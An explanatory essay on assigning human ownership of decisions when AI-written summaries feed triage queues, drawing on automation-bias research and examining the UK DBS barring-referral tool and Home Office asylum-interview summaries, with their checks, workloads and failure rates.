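# Who decides when an AI-written draft feeds a triage queue: assigning and recording the human owner of a decision

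## What it means to own a decision that starts from an AI draft

The owner of a decision is the named person or role that has the authority, information and time to settle a question and must answer for the result. In most offices, a colleague, a form or a file note has usually shaped the matter before it reaches the owner. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, now do part of this preparation by summarising letters, drafting replies and scoring cases by urgency or risk. Organisations that work this way usually say that a human still makes the decision. Whether that is true depends on which decision they mean, and on what the person saw, had time to consider and could change.

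### One complaint, five decisions

In an invented example, a tenant emails her housing association a three-page complaint. Nearly all of it is about a boiler contractor who missed three appointments, which lost her two days' wages, and she wants compensation. Near the end she mentions that the carbon monoxide alarm in the hall went off twice last week, and that she took the battery out because the noise frightened her children. A language model turns the email into one sentence, "The tenant complains of three missed boiler appointments and requests compensation for lost earnings." It also proposes the category "missed appointment" and a low priority.

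The complaint joins several hundred others in a triage queue, a list of incoming cases that someone closes, ranks or passes on before anyone examines them in full. The software puts urgent cases at the top, so this one waits eight days before a clerk opens it. The clerk sees the summary and could open the email with one click. He could close the case with a standard apology, but the tenant wants money, so he passes it to a complaints officer. The officer reads the same summary, looks up the contractor's log, finds three missed visits, awards £90 and signs. The record shows that the officer decided the complaint, although nobody decided that the alarm did not matter.

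The email went through at least five decisions on the way, and each could have a different owner.

| Decision | What settled it in the example | Who could own it |
|---|---|---|
| What the summary includes | The model's output, under instructions someone wrote months earlier | The manager who approved the tool and its instructions |
| The order of cases | The proposed priority | The team leader who runs the queue |
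| Closing the case | The clerk, who chose not to | The clerk, within written limits |
| Escalating it (passing it to someone with more authority) | The clerk, because of the request for money | The clerk, or a safety specialist for some kinds of case |
| The final outcome | The officer | The officer |

The officer owned the award. The contents of the summary and the eight-day wait had no owner in practice, because nobody at the housing association reviewed and approved either. Closing a case deserves more attention than its place in the middle of the table suggests, because the most junior person in a triage queue often has the most final say. Had the clerk closed this case, his decision would have been final, and no officer would ever have seen the complaint.

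### Reviewing and signing

The summary is an intermediate output, meaning anything an AI system produces for a person to use before a decision, such as a draft, score or prediction. The tenant's email is the source material, the original document the model used to make the output. A reviewer checks an output before anyone uses it. The reviewer and the decision owner may be different people or the same person, as when the officer both checks the summary and settles the claim. Offices often blur the two roles.

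Sign-off is the recorded act of approving an output. The record shows a name and a time, which look the same whether the signer spent four seconds on the case or forty minutes. Review depth is how much checking came before the signature, from a glance at the draft to a full reading of the source material. The officer did some real checking when she compared the summary with the contractor's log, but the log could only confirm what the summary already contained. The alarm was an omission, a relevant fact missing from the output, and reading that one sentence more carefully would not have revealed it.

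The housing association could truthfully say it had two humans in the loop, meaning people who must act before an AI output takes effect. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, observed that organisations often treat human oversight as a check at the end of the process, with no clear rule on when a person must step in or who is accountable.

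### Automation bias

Neither the clerk nor the officer opened the email. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits in the 1990s would have recognised the pattern as automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests and to overlook what it leaves out or gets wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on it in 1999. They distinguished two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. (An omission in a summary is a gap in the text. An error of omission is the reader's failure to act on what fell into the gap.)

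*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students worked through a simple flight simulation of 100 events. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever something needed a response. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a false instruction on six others.

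*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students with only the gauges missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed about 65% of the false instructions. They still did better overall, with roughly 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so an organisation that adopts such a tool can improve on average and do worse on the cases the tool misses. The students were not professionals, but pilots in a more realistic simulator did much the same. Nearly all of them shut down an engine on a false fire warning, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

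Skitka's team later tested several obvious remedies in an experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students in training that they must verify did not reduce errors of commission or omission. Explicit training about automation bias cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission. The clerk and the officer were a similar two-person crew, and each had some reason to suppose that the other had looked. In the original experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

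A three-page email takes minutes to read, though, while a cockpit gauge takes only a glance. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that the term applies only where the person had contrary evidence within reach. In weak automation bias, which the paper associates with negligence, someone never consults that evidence. In strong automation bias, someone sees it and follows the machine anyway. Errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. If the clerk had an hour for twenty complaints, leaving the email unopened looks like weak automation bias. If he had 400 complaints to clear in a seven-hour shift, he had about a minute for each, and the person who set that number bears more responsibility than he does. An organisation that records both cases as clerk error will retrain the clerk in the second case, when it should change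 the quota.

### Drafting and deciding

In ordinary speech, drafting means proposing something that another person may still change or throw away, while deciding means settling the question so that other people act on the answer. UK data protection law uses a finer test, "meaningful human involvement", which depends on whether a person really took part in the decision.

A draft can still settle a matter that it does not formally decide. It can leave out a fact, as with the alarm, so that the reader never gets to weigh it. Its classification can also change the question. Once the complaint was labelled "missed appointment", it became a question about money, and the officer answered that question correctly. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues more generally that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system turns need into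 a predicted cost or risk into a probability. Order matters too, because a person who sees the machine's answer first tends to notice the facts that fit it. The draft also becomes the default, because replacing it takes work that someone must find time for, while accepting it takes one click.

The share of text that a machine wrote is therefore a poor guide to who decided. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a position paper that argues from illustrative cases, compares two academics reviewing a colleague's manuscript. One forms her own view and has a model polish the wording. The other submits objections that a model generated and that he could not defend if challenged. Both used AI, but only the second has handed over the judgment. Ye calls the result an unowned judgment, one that no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind. On Ye's account, a reviewer may still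 adopt a model's criticism if she has assessed it, agrees with it and can defend it. Ye proposes identifying in advance the judgments for which somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, answer a challenge and correct errors. In the tenant's case, the officer could have done all of that for the £90, but no one could have done it for the eight days.

### What an owner needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when a person who supervises an AI system can reduce its risks. They concluded that oversight is ineffective if the person lacks any one of four things.

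Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A dead stop button doesn't provide it, and neither does a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to influence what happens. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Sterz and colleagues use self-control to mean that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can take this away, as can work so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, so that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests no more weight than they deserve.

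The officer had full control over the award but could not undo the delay. She did not know about the alarm, though she could have found out. Her self-control depended on how her afternoon was going. A manager who counts closed cases could skew her intentions by giving her a reason not to open the email. Sterz and colleagues saw a particular danger when one person both supervises a tool and relies on it to do her own job, because the two duties can conflict. They also noted that accountability can backfire, because a reviewer who must file a report each time she overrides the system may stop overriding it.

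Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for something, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, the person recorded as a decision's owner is responsible for it only if the organisation has given them the necessary powers, facts and working conditions. This is a philosophical claim, and they caution against applying it directly to law. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, offers some experimental support for its psychology. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less informed and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

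### The crumple zone and the signature

Suppose one of the tenant's children falls ill and a reporter asks how the housing association missed the warning. The only signature in the file is the officer's. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the failure. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

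One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct reading of the water level in a critical tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control back to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane.

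An officer with a one-sentence summary resembles the operators watching the wrong tank, but she had time and could have opened the email, while the Air France crew had about four minutes and a cockpit full of alarms. Elish also limited her argument to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside. Not every failure produces a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians who ran it largely escaped blame, partly because inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public.

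Contracts can settle in advance who is to blame if something goes wrong. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development tools, quotes the terms of one supplier, Sourcegraph, which make the customer "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use".

An older view, which many professions follow, conflicts with Elish's: one identified person signs and answers for everything above the signature. On this view, a draft's origin stops mattering once a competent person has adopted it. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation. English judges work under the same principle when they use AI. Their guidance makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name and, as the law firm Wiggin noted in *AI and the judiciary*, reminds them always to read the underlying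 documents. An earlier edition, the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Judicial Guidance*, said that judges need not generally describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

Naming a human owner gives the tenant somebody to complain to and stops staff from blaming the computer. Elish herself accepted that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Workers seem to want this arrangement too. *What Should I Do?* (2026) found that a majority of participants from Microsoft and Pfizer were content for AI to automate routine messages so long as they kept sign-off on the consequential ones.

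It is less certain whether a signature makes people check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them formally accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, though the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, criticised the signatory view more directly. He called it an "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to the visible outcome when the real choices are made earlier, in a system's design and authorisation. He was writing about software that runs continuously and sets its own intermediate goals, and he conceded that a human reviewer did preserve accountability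 when older tools merely summarised files or ranked options for an official. The housing association's software is much like those older tools, and there the concession seems too generous, because the summary left out the alarm.

Under the judges' version of the signatory view, the person who signs must also read the material. A triage queue exists so that people can sign without reading everything, so the signatory view and Elish's lead to different expectations of it. If the signatory view is sound, a named person with access to the source material should catch most serious omissions, and after a failure the organisation should be able to show what that person looked at. If Elish is right, the file will name someone, but people not named on it will have made the choices that mattered, such as what the summary had to include and how many cases made up a day's work.

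## Summaries of barring referrals at the UK Disclosure and Barring Service

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) is the public body that keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In October 2026 it published an account of a tool that summarises the evidence for the caseworkers who take the first look at a referral. A fact missing from a summary could matter as much as the tenant's alarm. The DBS says these caseworkers still make every decision. That claim is stronger here than it was at the housing association, because the caseworkers can open the original documents and appear to have reasonable time to read them.

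According to the Disclosure and Barring Service's *DBS barring referral guidance*, a barred person breaks the law by seeking, offering or doing "regulated activity" with a group they are barred from working with. Regulated activity includes certain paid and unpaid work, such as teaching or personal care. An employer who knowingly gives a barred person such work also breaks the law. The DBS *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) records almost 110,000 people on the barred lists, including 6,431 added in the previous year.

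Some criminal convictions and cautions lead to a bar with little or no discretion. Most of the judgment goes into the other cases. Anyone may refer these, but they mostly come from employers and public bodies. An employer must refer a worker it has removed from regulated activity because of harm or a risk of harm, even if the worker resigned first. Employers that fail to do so without good reason can be fined up to £5,000, according to Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*.

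The DBS has no power to investigate, so its caseworkers depend on what other organisations send, such as disciplinary minutes, witness statements, dismissal letters and social services records. It can require some organisations to hand over specific information, but a caseworker has to see a reason to ask.

### Who can close a case

The Disclosure and Barring Service's *DBS referrals guide* divides a typical discretionary case into five stages.

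| Stage | What the DBS has to settle | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial assessment | Whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and a link to regulated activity | Close, or gather information |
| 2. Information | Whether the conduct probably happened, or the risk exists | Close, or assess the risk |
| 3. Risk assessment | Whether future harm is likely enough to justify a bar | Close, or tell the person that the DBS is "minded to bar" them |
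| 4. Representations | What the person says in reply, normally within eight weeks | Reassess the case if they reply |
| 5. Final decision | Whether a bar is appropriate and proportionate | Bar, or take no further action |

At each stage, the DBS closes the case and writes to the person referred unless it finds enough justification to continue. The DBS Board is ultimately responsible for every decision, but caseworkers decide a large majority of cases, and the guide does not reserve closure at any stage for someone more senior.

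A senior officer must agree when the person referred was under 18 at the time of the behaviour, or when a case follows a separate process without the DBS's standard risk assessment, which is a structured review of the person's behaviour, attitudes and history. Both rules appear in the guide's account of stage three, so it is unclear whether the age rule also covers cases that a caseworker closes at stage one. Caseworkers can also escalate difficult cases to senior managers or to a committee of Board members. The guide's examples include disagreements between experts and cases where public confidence is the deciding factor in barring someone or taking no action. A caseworker can escalate a case for such a reason only if they know about the complication.

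The triage team uses the AI tool. The guide has no stage called triage, but triage is the first look at a case, so it corresponds most closely to stage one. Although nobody is put on a barred list at this stage, a caseworker's decision to close a case is final unless something brings the case back.

The safeguards protect mainly against wrongly barring someone, rather than wrongly closing a case. Before barring someone, the DBS sends them a copy of everything it relied on and gives them eight weeks to respond. Once barred, they can appeal to a tribunal on the ground that the DBS made an error of fact or law. When the DBS closes a case, it writes to the person referred, who has little reason to dispute the decision. The guide describes no appeal for the child, the care home resident or the employer who made the referral. The DBS can reopen a case if it receives more information or another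 referral, but the new information may be a report of further harm.

In its annual report, the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) reported a "quality rate of closures" of 99.94%, against a target of 99.75%. The measure covers cases closed over three years and counts those that the DBS later judged to have the wrong outcome, so a mistaken closure that nobody revisits counts as correct. The figures run only to March 2026, when the summary tool was still in trial.

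Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government, sets a clearer limit. It uses AI summaries to send complaints to the right team and to identify urgent ones, but never to decide what action to take on a complaint. This rules out closing a case based on a summary, which is the greater danger at the DBS, though it would not have prevented the tenant's eight-day wait.

### How the summary reaches the caseworker

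The Barring Referral AI Summary Tool handles referrals that arrive through the DBS's online portal, as more than 80% of referrals now do. Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI and quotes the DBS's published record at length, describes three models with different tasks.

The tool starts with the evidence documents in the referral. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B writes captions for images, and Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 handles the search. Titan is an embedding model, which turns a passage of text into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can find the passages closest to a given question. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B then writes the text from the search results. OpenAI has released this model for anyone to download and run, and Amazon hosts all three models on its Bedrock service, so OpenAI does not receive the referrals. The DBS also stated that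 none of the data is used to train the models.

The result is a PDF of key points, each with a citation to the document it came from. An automated contextual grounding check looks for information in the text that the retrieved passages do not support, and an automated reasoning check tests whether each response follows logically from the available evidence.

When a caseworker first opens a case, the software attaches the PDF to it, so the caseworker can read the summary before forming any view of the evidence.

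### Why an omission passes every check

Suppose a care home refers a night worker it dismissed for shouting at a resident. In the 70-page file, the referral form, the dismissal letter and most of the disciplinary minutes concern the shouting. On page 58, a colleague mentions that another resident often had bruised wrists after this man's shifts, and nobody at the hearing asked her about it.

The search finds many passages about the shouting but misses the line about the wrists. The text model then writes that the worker shouted at a resident once, apologised and had no earlier warnings. These statements are all true and cite the right documents. The grounding check finds support for every sentence, and the reasoning check finds no faulty inference. The caseworker sees a single lapse of temper and closes the case.

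Illingworth makes the same point about the real tool, noting that neither automated check tests whether the search retrieved the right passages. A summary can miss a whole page of the referral and still pass both checks. It could also pass both if the image model wrote a poor caption for a photograph of an injury.

The citations and checks all trace statements in the summary back to the evidence. This helps catch invented or distorted statements, which are a real risk with language models. Finding the bruises would mean starting with the 70 pages and looking for what the summary left out. More citations would not help, because a citation can only accompany something the model wrote.

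People miss things in long files too. A tired caseworker might have skimmed past page 58 without AI, and a good summary might have pointed her to it. The case for the tool depends on how often each happens, but Illingworth noted in November 2026 that nobody had published a figure for the tool's accuracy. A fair comparison would also need an accuracy figure for caseworkers reading on their own.

### Testing and workload

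The DBS tested the tool first on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It then moved the tool into "public beta", a stage at which real users work on real cases while development continues.

The real cases were the most informative part of the testing, but 140 is a small number for finding rare omissions. If the tool left out something important in one case in a hundred (a rate invented for this calculation), a sample of 140 would have about a one-in-four chance of containing no such case, while the live queue would contain about 12 a month. The testers would also have had to read each file in full to notice omissions. The page limit on the redacted cases is another weakness, because a search can leave more out of a longer file.

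The triage team has about 16 people and receives about 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 cases per person.

- 1,200 cases divided by 16 people is 75 cases each a month.
- Over 20 working days, that is 3.75 cases a day.
- With seven working hours a day, each case gets at most 112 minutes.

Leave, meetings, training and paperwork reduce this time. If they take a quarter of it, 84 minutes remain. At two minutes a page, a caseworker could read a 40-page file in that time but not a 60-page one. The 84 minutes is an average, and a few very long files could use up the time for many short ones.

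Even so, this is far more than the minute per complaint that made the housing clerk's signature almost meaningless. A DBS caseworker who closes an ordinary case without opening the documents could not easily blame the workload. That may change, because referrals from employers and other providers of regulated activity rose by 32%, 14% and 9% in three successive years, about 64% in total. If the DBS relies on the summaries to handle further growth, caseworkers will have less time to read the files.

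### What the public record covers

The DBS disclosed all this through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which UK public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. The government publishes the completed records in a repository on GOV.UK. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires central government departments to use the standard and encourages other public bodies to do so. The DBS is an arm's-length body, which means it carries out a government function but sits outside its sponsor department, the Home Office. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out plans to extend the standard to more bodies of this kind. Coverage still has gaps. In June 2026, the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group found that neither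 of the Home Office's own AI tools for asylum cases appeared in the repository.

Most of the template's fields about human decisions come under "deployment context". Field 3.1 covers how the tool fits into the wider process. In the *DBT Business Growth Service AI summariser*, a record for a tool that summarises financial support for businesses, officials used this field to explain that the output was a simple summary of information already on a website. The next fields cover human review, scale of use, staff training, and appeals. Elsewhere, the template has a place for the senior official responsible for the tool and a table of risks and mitigations.

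The DBS wrote that "the Triage caseworkers still review the evidence and make all decisions as before." It acknowledged in its table of risks that "Caseworkers may place undue reliance on AI generated summaries." Its mitigations were training, guidance, mandatory review of source material, management oversight and quality assurance.

Illingworth objects that all these measures amount to telling people to rely on the machine less. That is a little overstated for management oversight and quality assurance, which involve someone other than the caseworker, but it fits the rest. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, neither instructions to verify nor training reduced errors of omission.

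Mandatory review of source material is the most important measure, because a caseworker who read all 70 pages would probably find the bruises. The public record cannot show whether this happens, because it describes the tool and the process around it but does not identify who closed a particular case or which documents that person opened. The senior official it lists for the tool is not the decision owner for the night worker's referral. Only the DBS's own case files could show how thoroughly caseworkers review the material. Caseworkers record their reasoning on a standard template, but a caseworker can give sound reasons for closing a case without knowing what is on page 58.

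The record is still useful because it lets outsiders compare what the DBS promises with the number of cases and staff. The DBS also rated its exposure to new technologies, including AI, as a red risk in April 2025 and March 2026.

### Caseworkers who disregard the machine

There is good evidence that people in similar jobs do not simply follow a machine's suggestions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 triage meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decided whether to investigate each one. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from past records to predict whether the child would be removed from home within two years.

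The caseworkers read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached an initial view before looking at the score. They welcomed scores that matched their view, and the researchers never saw them question such a score. They found mid-range scores useless. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, often by pointing out that the model put too much weight on the past or lacked information about the family's current circumstances.

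Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and took the ambiguity about a child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues already dealing with the family. Across the referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate.

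They acknowledged that their evidence came from one county soon after the tool arrived, and that the caseworkers knew about the cameras. Studies elsewhere have found larger effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others and reduced later reports of maltreatment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), another field experiment, found that teams consulted a risk score in at least 73% of decisions although they were free to ignore it. Caseworkers therefore follow a score only some of the time, and following it can do good.

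The timing may explain part of the difference, since the Colorado teams had already formed a view when they saw the number. The studies also differed in their tools and staff, and none isolated the effect of timing. At the DBS, the summary is available as soon as the caseworker opens the case.

A score also leaves different work for the person than a summary does. The Colorado model did not use the new report, so the caseworkers still had to read it, which took them an average of four and a half minutes and gave them information the model had not used. When a family they had decided not to investigate had a score of 19, they could see the disagreement and had to discuss it.

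A summary comes from the same documents that the caseworker would otherwise read. If she reads only the summary, she has no view of her own to compare it with and won't notice if a fact is missing. She can check the facts it does include by following citations to the original pages, whereas the Colorado caseworkers could hardly examine a calculation with 460 possible inputs. Eiermann and colleagues left open how caseworkers would respond to newer AI tools that analyse descriptions of the alleged harm, the kind of material the DBS tool summarises.

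The DBS could use the Colorado order. A caseworker would read the file, note what mattered and only then open the summary, which might draw her attention to something she had missed. This would give up most of the time the tool saves, so the DBS might prefer to do it for a sample of closed cases. It already lists sampling among its safeguards. To catch omissions, the second reader would have to start with the documents, because one who started with the summary could miss page 58 for the same reason as the first reader.

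## Summaries of asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

The Home Office decides who may stay in the UK as a refugee. In April 2026 it began giving all its asylum caseworkers a tool that writes a short summary of an applicant's interview transcript. As at the DBS, the caseworker can open the full documents and remains the decision owner. The Home Office compared how long people spent on the source material with and without a summary, which gives a rough measure of review depth.

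### The decision and the two tools

A person qualifies as a refugee if they have a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson described the decision-maker's task in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. The law requires the decision-maker to consider all the material facts, meaning those that could affect the outcome. The test is subjective, because it concerns what the applicant fears, but has objective elements, because conditions in the country must support that fear. The evidence therefore comes from the applicant's interviews and from information about the country.

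The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool summarises interview transcripts, and its Asylum Policy Search (APS) tool finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in particular countries. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model through Microsoft's cloud service, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). The minister then responsible for asylum confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that the department does not use AI software to transcribe interviews (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

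A summary can do the most damage when a claim rests on something the applicant mentioned briefly. In an invented interview, a man spends two hours describing how a militia seized his family's farm. Near the end, while answering a question about his cousins, he says that he used to collect subscriptions for a political party that the government has since banned. A summary could describe the militia, the farm and his escape correctly and leave out the party. Yet his work for the party might bring his claim under one of the five Refugee Convention reasons, even if the land dispute does not. A decision-maker who relied on the summary would search the country information for militias and land, but not for how the government treats people who worked for the party.

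### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of ACS in the same two decision-making units. In May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Participants logged information about their own cases, 334 in the test group and 95 in the comparison group. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and acknowledged that they might not be typical and that all its methods relied on self-reporting.

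Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. With the remaining summaries, the test group spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than the comparison group.

After the first trial, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey. Of these, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would have kept using it, but only 42% felt that it gave them the right amount of information. The survey also found that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. Campaigners have since quoted the 23% as a share of caseworkers, but it matches six of the 26 people who replied. The second survey drew six replies, and the Home Office left it out of the analysis.

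To measure quality, the Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups with Calibre, its system for recording quality assessments. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion in each group and attributed none of the failures to the tool. In 11 interviews, nobody felt that the summary had influenced their decision. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions.

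This is weak evidence about the effects of wrong summaries, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged to be wrong. Skitka's cockpit experiment would likewise have shown only a benefit if she had left out the events that the aid missed. The interviews add little, because people can describe their use of a machine inaccurately, as the pilots with the false fire warning did.

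The withdrawn summaries were the Home Office's best material for testing whether people still read transcripts closely. If the 334 logged cases were those left after the withdrawals, the specialists had withdrawn about 33 summaries. Once those cases were closed, the Home Office could have given each faulty summary and its transcript to several other decision-makers and counted how many noticed the fault.

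### Twenty-three minutes

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the time people spent on a transcript without the tool, they spent about 72 minutes without it and about 49 with it. If the 49 minutes include reading the summary, they spent even less time on the transcript itself.

Some of the test group may have skipped or skimmed pages. Others may have read every page but faster, because knowing the outline of a story makes it easier to follow. People may also have reread less. The Home Office describes the tool as a way to speed up "(re)familiarisation" with a case, and users said the summary refreshed their memory.

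Faster reading would not harm the man with the farm, because the decision-maker would still reach the line about the party. He could lose his claim if she skipped pages. The effect of less rereading is harder to judge. A decision-maker who read the whole transcript once, then went back only to the summary, would write her decision with the summary freshest in her mind and might forget the party.

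The time saving may be overstated. Participants knew they were trying out a time-saving tool, and they recorded their own times. Only 15 people at a time supplied the comparison figures, so a few slow readers could have raised the average. The specialists may also have withdrawn summaries mainly from the longer or more complicated interviews, which would have left the test group with easier transcripts.

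Quicker searching probably explains little of the time saved, because the summaries did not refer to places in the transcript. Some users said in interviews that this was why they had saved hardly any time. The designers left references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and the Home Office wrote that it could revisit that choice. APS does give references, and its designers required users to open the full country note.

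Whether someone could read a whole transcript in 49 minutes depends on its length and their reading pace. The Home Office wrote that transcripts can run to 50 pages or more but gave no average. A minute a page may be enough for short questions and answers, and at that pace 49 minutes would nearly cover a 50-page interview. At two minutes a page, the pace in the DBS estimate, it would cover about 25 pages. The 72 minutes that people spent without the tool would cover only 36 pages at that pace, so some of them may already have been skimming long transcripts.

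The Home Office says the summary only orients decision-makers. In a second written answer, Norris told Parliament that nobody could use ACS by itself to decide a claim, and that decision-makers must first read all the evidence and case notes about the applicant. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, an article in the newsletter The Slow AI, argues that the saving exists only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record". This goes too far, because a good outline can speed up a complete reading. But if decision-makers do read everything, the time saved must come from faster reading, less rereading or errors in the logs. Time records alone cannot distinguish any of these from skipped pages.

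Pressure on the office makes skipping more likely. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), examined the quality of decisions in the second half of 2025. It found that quality had fallen to an "unacceptable level" and that a strong focus on productivity had contributed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service. ACS cannot explain that decline, because its full rollout came later. But the finding suggests that a manager who needs more decisions will probably want the 23 minutes saved to go to the next case.

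### Checks after the rollout

The Home Office rolled out APS to all decision-makers from July 2025 and ACS from April 2026. Most of the public evidence about ACS in live use comes from responses to freedom of information requests, including FOI2026 10371. According to The Slow AI, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries in the first four months. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22% of those checked.

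The Slow AI does not explain what happened to the remaining 19 summaries. The Home Office sends any summary that fails or is flagged to a second review, and 56 summaries had one. If all 45 failures were among them, so were 11 others. Some of the 19 may have been flagged without a verdict, but there were too few second reviews to cover all 19 as well as the failures. Leaving out the 19 raises the failure rate to 24%, and counting them all as failures raises it to 32%.

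Of the 56 summaries reviewed a second time, 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. If all 45 first-round failures had a second review, at least 15 of them did not fail again. Specialists looking for faults therefore often disagreed about whether a summary was good enough, so a hurried decision-maker would probably struggle to judge one too.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners as calling the pilot's 9% significantly lower than the 22% and 15%, but the tests were different.

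| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a score of 2 or below for consistency |
| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |

The live marking form has five criteria, and a summary can fail only on usefulness or factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a poor score does not fail the summary. The summary of the farm seizure could pass with a low mark for relevance, because it would be consistent with the transcript and would quickly give a reader most of the story. A specialist might still decide that such a large gap made it useless, but the form does not require this. In the pilot, missing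 information was itself a reason to withdraw a summary.

The live failure rate therefore cannot show whether the tool has become worse since 2024. More than 45 summaries might have failed under a stricter rule on omissions, but some of the 45 may have been accurate summaries that a specialist found unhelpful.

Open Rights Group estimated that the specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries, assuming a total of about 70,000 based on an average of 17,515 cases a month. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. If the true number were 20,000, the share would be about 1%. This difference has little effect on estimates of how often the tool fails. If the specialists had picked the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate at first review would probably be between 17% and 28%, whichever total is right.

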